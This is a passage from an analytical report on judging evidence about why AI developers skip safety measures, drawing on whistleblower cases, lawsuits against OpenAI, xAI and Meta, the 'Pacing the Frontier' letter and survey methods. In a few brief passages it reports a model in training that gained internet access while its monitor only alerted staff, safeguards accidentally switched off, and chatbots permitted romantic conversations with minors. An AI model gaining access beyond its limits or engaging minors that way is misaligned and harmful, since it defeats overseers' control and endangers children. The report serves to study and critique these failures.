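| Sworn testimony | What the witness saw, heard and did | The lawyers who choose the witnesses and the questions | Matters irrelevant to the lawsuit, and whatever the witness can't recall |
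| Named recollection | What the work was like, and what managers told the witness | The witness, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement | Discussions among more senior people |
| Anonymous recollection | That there may be a problem, and where to look for it | The source, and then the journalist | The source's role, motives and distance from the decision |

This ranking has exceptions. An executive's on-the-record account of a decision she took part in is better evidence of the reason for it than a junior employee's email repeating a rumour. Some messages are also less candid than they look, because managers who expect a lawsuit may write them with a court in mind.

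### Who speaks up, and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, in 7%. The person the press called the whistleblower was not always the one who first exposed the case. Dyck and colleagues credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

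Employees who exposed a fraud often suffered for it. In 45% of these cases, the employee did not come forward by name. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have been fired, to have quit under duress or to have had their responsibilities changed significantly. These are the employees' own claims, but the true deterrent may be even larger, because the study includes only people who decided that speaking up was worth the risk.

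Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. This suggests that many employees elsewhere know about a fraud and keep quiet. An employee who reveals that an AI developer skipped a voluntary safety measure can seldom expect such a reward, and may own shares in the developer that would lose value. A lack of public complaints from a developer's staff is therefore weak evidence that they are content.

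The comparison with fraud is limited. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so Dyck and colleagues can't tell which meant to deceive and which were merely negligent. Leaving a safety measure unused is also often legal, and when it is, an employee has less to report and less legal protection for reporting it.

### Why public critics don't represent the staff

Employees who think their company is careless have more reason to speak publicly than satisfied ones. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 safety staff think it is reckless and the other 80 think it is careful. If each critic has a 10% chance of speaking out and each satisfied employee has a 1% chance, on average 2 critics and 0.8 satisfied employees will speak out. About 71% of the people we hear from will be critics, although critics make up 20% of the staff.

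Agreements that forbid criticism have the opposite effect. If such an agreement cuts each critic's chance of speaking to 2%, we should expect 0.4 critics and 0.8 defenders to speak, so only a third of the people we hear from will be critics, even though the staff's opinions are the same in both cases. We therefore can't work out how common a complaint is by counting resignation letters. We need to survey the staff.

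Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders who raise concerns, estimates that he put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also relays a claim from the online forum LessWrong that the terms had bound more than 500 former employees for life. OpenAI dropped the requirement in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported on it, and said it would release former employees from existing agreements unless they were mutual.

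Few people would risk most of their savings for a complaint they didn't believe, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right. The agreements matter more for interpreting what other former staff said. Those who signed risked losing equity if they criticized the company but not if they praised it, so former staff's public statements before mid-2024 probably make OpenAI look better than they thought it was.

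### What the current policies allow

In a second dispute, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require them to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied this, and a few months after the dispute, in October 2024, it published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI (2026) says that under the revised policy it prohibits retaliation, runs an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. But current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

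The exception for trade secrets affects what the public hears. A former employee may be able to tell a regulator which safeguard the company turned down and how much it would have cost, but telling a newspaper would be risky. Writing about the company's culture is safer, which could be one reason so many resignation letters are vague about individual decisions.

In late 2025, when Anthropic was about to publish its own whistleblowing policy, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific guarantees. It also pointed out that complaints go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. California's Senate Bill 53 gives some AI employees legal protection, but compared with an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, it covers fewer people and sets a higher threshold for what they may disclose.

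Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants developers to publish how many concerns their staff raise internally and what happens to them. Such figures would help outsiders a great deal by showing whether ten public complaints were most of the concerns staff had raised or a small fraction of them. At the time of Transformer's report, OpenAI had not committed to publishing these figures. Koch also said that one AI company, which he didn't name, had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

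A good written policy may not reassure employees who see what happens to others. AIWI lists a report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and email, to work out who could have leaked information to journalists. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, whom the Wall Street Journal described as alignment and safety researchers. A spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, answered that it matters a great deal what kind of information this was. This distinction matters because OpenAI's statement could describe either an ordinary security dismissal, such as for copying a model's weights, or retaliation for passing on a safety concern.

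### The whistleblower collection

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22 of them. Six involve named people, including Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents, and Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a research paper. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures made to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, which counts against the idea that whistleblowers go to the press at the first disagreement. AIWI finds that each case led to some change at the company, but this is weak evidence that whistleblowing usually works, because people whose complaints changed nothing are less likely to become known and be included in such a collection. AIWI also says it didn't contact any of the companies to check the accounts.

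Six of the 16 anonymous cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. A company with more employees, more press coverage or more unhappy staff will produce more leaks whatever its safety record, so these counts don't show that those two companies are the worst. Some of the disclosures are still informative. In April 2025 insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that testers had worked on earlier versions of the models, not the ones it released. Anyone with access to the test records could check both claims. If they are true, OpenAI had testing in mind and knew how to do it, so a wish to avoid delay is a more likely reason than inattention or lack of expertise. But the claims don't show whether OpenAI was hurrying because of its rivals.

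### Seeing the refusal but not the reason

A safety researcher whose proposed measure is rejected can testify to the rejection and to any explanation the manager gave, but often wasn't present when executives discussed the budget, the release date and the lawyers' advice. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). He had led a team and argued with the company's leaders over its priorities, so he was a good witness to what they put first. But a company could put products first because it fears its rivals, wants the revenue or thinks the danger is still far off.

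Some departures reveal even less about a company's reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, said in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't say why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but that would be true at a company held back by any of the eight causes.

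It helps to separate what an insider saw from what others told them and what they concluded. The insider's word may be enough for what they saw. For their conclusions, we should ask whether a colleague with different views would have drawn a different conclusion from the same facts.

### David Robinson on OpenAI

David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that OpenAI is failing to take the care he thinks necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

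He mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, sets out his argument that a method based on trial and error more or less guarantees some errors, and that these become more serious as the models become more capable. If a loss of control could be irreversible, there may be no second attempt. A nuclear power station can tolerate mistakes by its staff because its designers add layers of protection that still work when a person or a machine fails.

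Robinson's examples include the attack on Hugging Face and the later incident in which a model in training gained internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut that model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. He also mentions the safeguards that Anthropic accidentally switched off. He attributes such failures to a fast, loosely organised way of working rather than to one company's bad luck.

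Robinson calls the cause "culture", which is not one of the eight candidate causes but could include several of them. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a safety approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". This is close to a belief that the risk is small, since damage that a company can repair later is less serious than damage it can't. The accidental failures point to inattention. He also says that AI companies should use the safety expertise that other industries have, which suggests that AI companies lack it. But a company that could hire such experts and hasn't must have some other reason as well.

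His essay gives less support to fear of rivals as the reason. A developer racing its competitors would hurry from launch to launch, but so would one that wanted to sell its products sooner. He also thinks the problem goes deeper than particular rules or new laws. If only fear of rivals held a company back, it would change quickly once a law bound every developer.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pause of September 2026 and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra support this reply, but Robinson could answer that pausing after an incident is what iterative deployment involves. The two sides mostly agree about what OpenAI does but disagree about whether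 it is enough.

Robinson was well placed to see whether the company's safety work met its own standards, and he is more credible because he is partly criticising the results of his own work. But he may not have been present when executives chose launch dates. Some readers were more suspicious, and one commenter quoted by 爱范儿 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That would be useful to know, but wealth mainly explains why someone can afford to speak. It doesn't affect how likely their claims are to be true, unless they now have money in a rival.

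### Former xAI staff on xAI

In February 2026, two former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spoke anonymously to The Verge (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). The first said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said that the company had let its safety team go and that little review remained apart from basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The second said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk wanted a less restrained model because, to Musk, "safety means censorship, in a sense".

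Musk replied that safety is everyone's job, according to the headline of MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site. His reply doesn't contradict the claim that xAI had no separate safety team, and the organisation chart he posted didn't mention one. Whether other people did the safety work is still in dispute. The second source said that engineers released changes immediately and that for a long time no human reviewed them. If that is wrong, xAI could easily show it by naming who checks a model before release and who can stop the release. The Future of Life Institute's criticism of xAI's release procedures gives some support to the former staff's account.

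Of the two accounts, the one about xAI contains much better evidence of an ideological objection. But that evidence is an interpretation of Musk's thinking by one anonymous source, who qualified it with "in a sense". Both sources also described a company trying to catch up with OpenAI and others, which fits fear of rivals. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that Musk said he had reorganised xAI to "improve speed of execution", which fits a dislike of delay.

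| Candidate cause | Robinson's account of OpenAI | Former staff's account of xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of rivals | Weak support, from the pace of launches | Some support, from the effort to catch up |
| Direct cost or delay | Some support, from the pace of launches | Some support, from the stress on speed |
| Belief that the risk is small | Good support, from optimism about later repairs | Little |
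| Lack of staff or expertise | Some support, from neglect of other industries' methods | Little, since the company reportedly let its team go |
| Ideological objection | None | The best support, but from a single anonymous source |
| Inattention | Some support, from accidental failures | Little |

Neither account gives much reason to suspect that doubt about the measures or fear of liability was a motive. To tell whether ideology or speed better explains xAI's decisions, we could look at measures that an engineer could implement in an afternoon without annoying customers. A company that only wants to move fast would adopt many of them, but a company whose owner regards safeguards as censorship would still refuse those that limit what the model says.

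Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by then, but their departures don't count as six more complaints about safety. One departing employee wrote that all AI companies were building the same thing and that it was boring. Others were starting their own companies, perhaps with help from the shares they received when SpaceX bought xAI. MEXC and The Decoder repeat The Verge's interviews, so they aren't additional sources.

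A named former employee, the engineer Devin Kim, has since made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against xAI in a California court. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about the safety of its Grok chatbot, shortly before he was due to present them to the company's leaders. A legal complaint states only what one side hopes to prove, but this one is still somewhat better evidence than an anonymous interview, because Kim has put his name to it and xAI's lawyers can demand his messages and question him under oath.

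### What ExxonMobil's documents could show

Documents are most useful when someone can compare what a company wrote privately with what it told the public. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did this for the oil company ExxonMobil in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They collected 187 documents: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 New York Times advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion columns). They classified each by whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people. They separately counted doubts that were reasonable at the time, such as doubts about whether people were the cause up to 1995, when the United Nations' climate panel first concluded that they were.

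Among the ExxonMobil documents that took a position on human-caused climate change, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged it. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

ExxonMobil had complained that its accusers relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements", and had challenged people to read all the documents it had released. Supran and Oreskes responded by including every document the company had put forward in its defence. This is a good way to deal with selection bias, because the company could hardly object that its critics had chosen those documents.

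Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, later published a comment alleging "at least two methodological flaws" in the study, according to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He objected that the study covered less than 3% of the company's advertorials in the newspaper, and that it blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. That difference would matter if one company had known the science and the other had bought the advertisements.

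Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that most of the missing advertorials had nothing to do with climate change. They also cited a 1983 report in which Mobil's staff described how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. In an addendum, they searched 1,448 advertisements and found 39 from the original period, 1989 to 2004, that took a position on human-caused climate change. Of these, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged it. Over all years, from 1972 to 2009, the share expressing doubt was 51%.

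The objection about sampling therefore changed the figure but not the conclusion. The comparison with the internal documents still has a weakness, because only 4 of the 20 documents that took a position date from the years of the original advertorials. The peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison because many appeared in those years.

The study shows that the company's advertisements contradicted its scientists. It doesn't show why the company ran them, though protecting its business is the obvious guess. A similar study of an AI developer could test whether the company really believed a risk was small. If its staff rated the risk as serious in internal assessments while its press office called it remote, we could rule out that belief as the reason for not adopting a safety measure, but we would still have to choose among the other possible reasons.

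### Allegation, excerpt and finding

Court records contain allegations, excerpts and findings, which readers easily confuse. An allegation is what one side says happened. An excerpt is part of a document or testimony that a side offers as proof. A finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing both sides, and it covers only the questions the law required them to answer.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms contains all three. In January 2026, Reuters reported, the state filed internal messages about Meta's AI chatbots and alleged that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had rejected his safety staff's advice and declined to impose reasonable limits to protect minors from sexual conversations. The excerpts were less direct than the allegation. In a message from March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and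 that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, attributing the decision to Zuckerberg. None of the messages in the filing came from Zuckerberg.

That message is good evidence that Meta considered parental controls and rejected them, so we can rule out that it overlooked them. It is weaker evidence of who decided, because the writer was repeating what others had said, and it includes no reason for the decision. Notes from a February 2024 meeting record that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed and wanted to frame the matter around "choice and non-censorship". This looks like an ideological objection. But the notes are partly about how to present the policy, so they may record the reason Meta planned to give rather than Zuckerberg's actual reason.

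Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, pointing out that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The verdict doesn't settle why the chatbots lacked parental controls, because the jury didn't have to decide that.

An earlier leak gives stronger evidence of approval within Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of about 200 pages that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. According to AIWI, Meta's legal team, engineering staff and chief ethicist had all approved the document. Meta called those passages mistakes and removed them. The passages could have been mistakes even if all of them approved the document, since they may not have read every example.

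Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission, produced testimony as well as documents. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the board accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He also said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The oath made Sutskever more likely to be honest about what he had heard, but what he had heard could still be wrong.

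Murati's own testimony bears more directly on safety measures. She said Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told her that the company's legal department didn't think a new model needed to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed releases. Another executive, Jason Kwon, gave her a different account when she checked with him. If she is right, Altman gave her a false reason for skipping a review. He could have done so to save time or because he had misunderstood the lawyers, and her testimony doesn't show which. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, so it never ruled on OpenAI's motives.

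### How lawyers choose excerpts

Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and its lawyers look for the few that help their case. What they find depends heavily on how many documents they search. Suppose that one message in 10,000 sounds damning out of context at a well-meaning company, and five in 10,000 do at a company that puts speed before safety. Lawyers who searched 100,000 messages would expect to find about 10 at the first company and 50 at the second. They would almost certainly find at least one at either, so a single damning quotation hardly distinguishes the two.

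If the lawyers search only the 100 messages about one decision, the chance of finding at least one such message is about 1% at the first company and 5% at the second. A quotation is then about five times as likely under the worse explanation. So a message that decision-makers wrote while making the decision is stronger evidence than a shocking remark from somewhere in the company. Knowing how many documents the lawyers went through also helps, although they seldom say.

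Lawyers also choose excerpts to fit the legal claim. New Mexico had to prove that Meta misled consumers, so it looked for messages showing that Meta knew about dangers it didn't disclose. Musk's lawyers had to prove that OpenAI's founders had broken a promise about its charitable purpose, so they quoted private notes in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote about money and control. A message about false alarms or a shortage of engineers might have better explained why a safety measure was missing, but it would have done little to help prove either claim.

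A company that complains its documents were quoted selectively usually has the rest and can publish them. In January 2026, OpenAI released longer passages from Brockman's notes and argued that Musk's lawyers had left out the negotiations with Musk that the notes were about, so readers could compare the two versions. If a company makes the same complaint but publishes nothing, we should give the complaint less weight but not ignore it, because its lawyers may have advised it to keep quiet until the trial.

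## What can surveys and open letters from employees show?

Lawyers pick the excerpts that help their case, and people who resign or leak documents aren't typical of the staff. A survey can avoid both problems by asking everyone the same questions, including employees who are content. But many people don't reply to surveys, some who do are afraid to be honest, and hardly anyone has asked AI developers' staff why their company didn't adopt a safety measure.

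### What researchers and journalists have asked

Much of the evidence is about employees' views of how dangerous AI is. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and initially published 12 of them. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing dangerously faster than humans' ability to control it. These accounts show that some employees don't think the risk is small,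 but the executives who reject a safety measure may still think it is.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. AIWI promises a report but says it won't compare or rank companies. Respondents also needn't name their employer, so the survey is unlikely to show any one developer's main reason for not adopting safety measures.

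AIWI has to check that respondents really work at these companies without learning who they are. It recruits through verified entry points, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory answers afterwards. These checks should stop most outsiders, though someone who recently left a company could probably pass them. AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection" also seems to conflict with its statement, elsewhere on the same page, that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A frightened employee might well notice this and decide not to complete it.

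A survey by Movchan Agency found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 42% of those asked about their silence feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the share who kept quiet about safety may be much lower. These fears are reasons for staying silent rather than for refusing a safety measure, but silence can lead to non-adoption because leaders can't consider a gap that nobody mentions to them. If silence is anywhere near this common, inattention and poor internal communication become more plausible causes of non-adoption.

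Little of this evidence concerns developers' reasons. The oldest that does comes from a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, which spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one person at an unnamed developer worried about its "lax approach to safety", which the report attributed to a wish not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another thought their employer's containment measures were too weak, even though the company believed that AI with human-level abilities could arrive soon.

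The first complaint is equally consistent with fear of rivals and dislike of delay. The second is evidence against one form of low perceived risk, the belief that the danger is decades away. Neither shows what reason the company's leaders gave. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of worried researchers, so satisfied researchers were probably less likely to take part. The interviews are more than two years old, and developers have changed many of their practices since.

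The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on accounts from a dozen employees at several developers. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. This fear may be a real reason for not pausing together, but it can't explain why a company doesn't adopt a filter that it could switch on alone.

Insiders also disagree about whether rivalry prevents companies from stopping. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate the extent to which the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania. One dissenter doesn't show that rivalry is a pretext, but a proper survey could measure how many experienced insiders agree with him.

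### What a signature on "Pacing the Frontier" shows

"Pacing the Frontier" is an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. It asks the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It also says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

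The letter's signatures, from more than a thousand insiders, mainly show support for its request, because people often sign a letter without agreeing with every sentence. They are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem that rivalry is the reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does describe a consensus that no developer can risk slowing down alone. But the request is mild, since it is for tools that could slow AI development later and not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signatories, said they "don't want a pause", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

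The organisers probably had to keep the wording mild to attract so many people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who praises the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it is deliberately ambiguous about the risks and goes about as far as it could without losing signatories. An earlier letter, from June 2024, was blunter. Its signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, as The Spokesman-Review reported. Only 13 current and former employees signed it, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. The earlier letter comes closer to naming a motive, although financial incentives could mean either cost or competition.

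An employee can agree with all of "Pacing the Frontier" without saying why their employer refused a particular measure. The letter is about the pressure not to slow research, but many known safety measures don't slow research much. One example is filtering on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and competitive pressure in general doesn't explain why nobody noticed that the filters were off.

Seventy signatories added a comment, according to a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on launch day (akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). None names a measure that the writer's employer turned down. The closest is from Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, who wrote that it "feels like" competition forces every developer to do as little as possible about catastrophic risks. This supports fear of rivals as a reason, but his wording suggests an impression rather than a decision he witnessed.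 Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, wrote that "The control points being implemented are the easy ones". That would fit direct cost, fear of rivals or a lack of expertise, depending on what makes the other control points hard.

Several people signed despite doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but he says he has seen it pressure developers to cut corners on safety. A follow-up interview could ask him which corners were cut and who made those decisions.

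### Why company endorsement matters

Anthropic's chief executive and several of its other founders signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within about a day. An employee who signs a letter their employer dislikes takes a risk, so their signature is good evidence of conviction. Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed takes less courage, and some people may do it to fit in.

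Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of employees who agree with a letter sign it, but only 1% of those who don't agree. Employees who agree are then ten times as likely to sign. If the chief executive's support raises these figures to 20% and 5%, the letter gets more signatures, but each is weaker evidence of agreement, because employees who agree are now only four times as likely to sign. When "Pacing the Frontier" launched, 267 people had signed it anonymously, including some at Anthropic, so the company's endorsement didn't remove every worry about being named. Those employees may have feared online abuse or a future employer more than their current one.

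Some of the executives who publicly blame rivals also signed the letter, so it doesn't independently confirm the companies' explanations. Ordinary researchers' signatures add some evidence, but those researchers hear their company's explanation at work and may be repeating it.

The senior signatories are still worth attention because people such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, are more likely than a recruiter to know what limits the company, although the explanation also excuses them.

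### The people who don't answer

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project saw "such strong consensus" in the letter. A rough count that Mowshowitz relays, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees and about 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the evening of the launch. The count's figure for Google, about 2%, is too high because it divides signatures from across Google by the headcount of Google DeepMind alone. The organisers also seem to have focused on well-known researchers. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter.

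Surveys have the same problem. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 200 answer a survey, and 120 of those (60%) blame release schedules for the company's missing safety measures. From the survey alone, the share of all employees who hold this view could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 800 agree, to 92%, if they all do. A pollster would usually report a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points, but this assumes that the 200 are like a random sample of the staff.

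People who don't respond may well differ from those who do. People with a grievance have more reason to answer, while people who fear retaliation or are bound by exit agreements have less, so we can't be sure which way the results are skewed. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, got replies from about a tenth of the people it contacted for its December 2024 survey. According to SMARTmania, the median answer put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10%. At least half of those who replied therefore gave 10% or more, but the share of everyone contacted who would say so could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

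These extremes are unlikely, and assumptions can narrow the range. If we assume that 30% to 60% of the 800 silent employees would blame release schedules, the true share is between 36% and 60%. The economist Charles Manski recommends showing the widest range first and then how each assumption narrows it, so that readers can reject the assumptions they find implausible.

Raising the response rate works better than making assumptions about the people who didn't answer. If 800 of the 1,000 employees had answered and 60% of them blamed release schedules, the share among all 1,000 would be between 48% and 68%. Researchers who can't reach that many people can pick 50 nonrespondents at random and try very hard to get answers from them. Fifty extra volunteers would be less useful, because they would probably resemble the volunteers who had already answered.

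### Methods for frightened respondents

Employees who do answer may still hide the truth if they think their employer could identify them. Two techniques let researchers estimate how common a sensitive experience is without learning whether any particular person has had it.

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show the first group four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams this year", and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I saw a manager reject a safety measure to protect a release date". If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.1, about 30% of the staff have seen this.

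The harmless statements hide individual answers but make the estimate very imprecise. With 100 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be almost 30 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 60%. Cutting the margin to 7 points would take about 3,200 respondents, far more than any developer's safety team could provide.

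Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, needs fewer people. In one common version, each respondent privately tosses a coin before answering whether they have seen a manager reject a safety measure to protect a release date. Anyone who gets heads says yes regardless, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly. Suppose 65% say yes. About 50% said yes because they got heads, so the other 15% came from the half who answered honestly. The true share is therefore about 15 out of 50, or 30%. An employer who saw one person's "yes" couldn't tell whether it was due to the coin toss, and in this example only 46% of those who said yes would have seen such a rejection.

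With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about 13 points, roughly twice that of a direct question that everyone answers honestly. People must also trust the method and follow the instructions. Some who get heads will refuse to say yes to something that sounds damaging, which makes the estimate too low. Neither technique helps with employees who never open the survey. Both are also better for measuring how often something happened than for learning why.

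### A questionnaire about refused measures

To learn about developers' reasons, researchers would need to ask about particular decisions. They could start with a fixed list of perhaps ten known measures, such as logging all internal use of unreleased models, and ask respondents which of these their company had turned down or only partly adopted. A fixed list is better than asking for examples, because respondents would tend to choose the cases that annoyed them most.

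For each measure, researchers should next ask whether the respondent was in the meeting, read the decision or only heard about it. They should then ask respondents to describe in their own words what objections people raised, before showing them any suggested answers. After that, they can ask what would have changed the decision.

| Would your company have adopted the measure if... | A "yes" suggests |
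|---|---|
| every rival had had to adopt it too? | Fear of rivals |
| it had cost nothing and delayed nothing? | Direct cost or delay |
| a good test had shown that it works? | Doubt that the measure works |
| a good test had shown that the danger was greater? | Belief that the risk is small |
| trained people had been available to build and run it? | Lack of staff or expertise |
| the law had protected the company from claims based on it? | Fear of legal liability |
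| somebody had brought it to the leaders' attention? | Inattention |

These questions ask directly about the operative reason. The second row is harder to interpret, because a measure that causes no delay also loses the company no ground to rivals. A "yes" there and a "no" in the first row suggests that the direct cost or delay was enough to block the measure. An ideological objection would produce "no" in every row, along with a description of the principle. A decision with several causes, each sufficient to block the measure, would also produce "no" in every row, so the questionnaire should also ask whether any combination of changes would have led the company to adopt it.

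Researchers could test individual insiders' claims by asking employees at several companies the same questions. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned in September 2026 that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are locked in a race. If this also explains which measures the companies leave unused, we would expect OpenAI's staff to answer "yes" more often to questions about the size of the danger, and Anthropic's staff to do so more often to questions about rivals. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The first two rows of the table would help to separate these two reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*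 (Nolan, 2026) reports both men's remarks.

Most employees can only guess what their leaders would have done without rivals, so a survey should make it easy to answer "I don't know." Many will also blame rivals because they hear that explanation most often. If people who were in the meeting where a decision was made blame rivals much less than people who weren't, that explanation is probably wrong for the decision.

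Specific questions also make it harder to keep respondents anonymous. If six people attended the meeting where a company rejected a logging system, a detailed account of that meeting narrows its author down to those six. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the written answers private and publishing only totals for groups of, say, ten or more. They would also need to question staff directly, since the Future of Life Institute's survey collects companies' official answers.

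### What employee reviews can add

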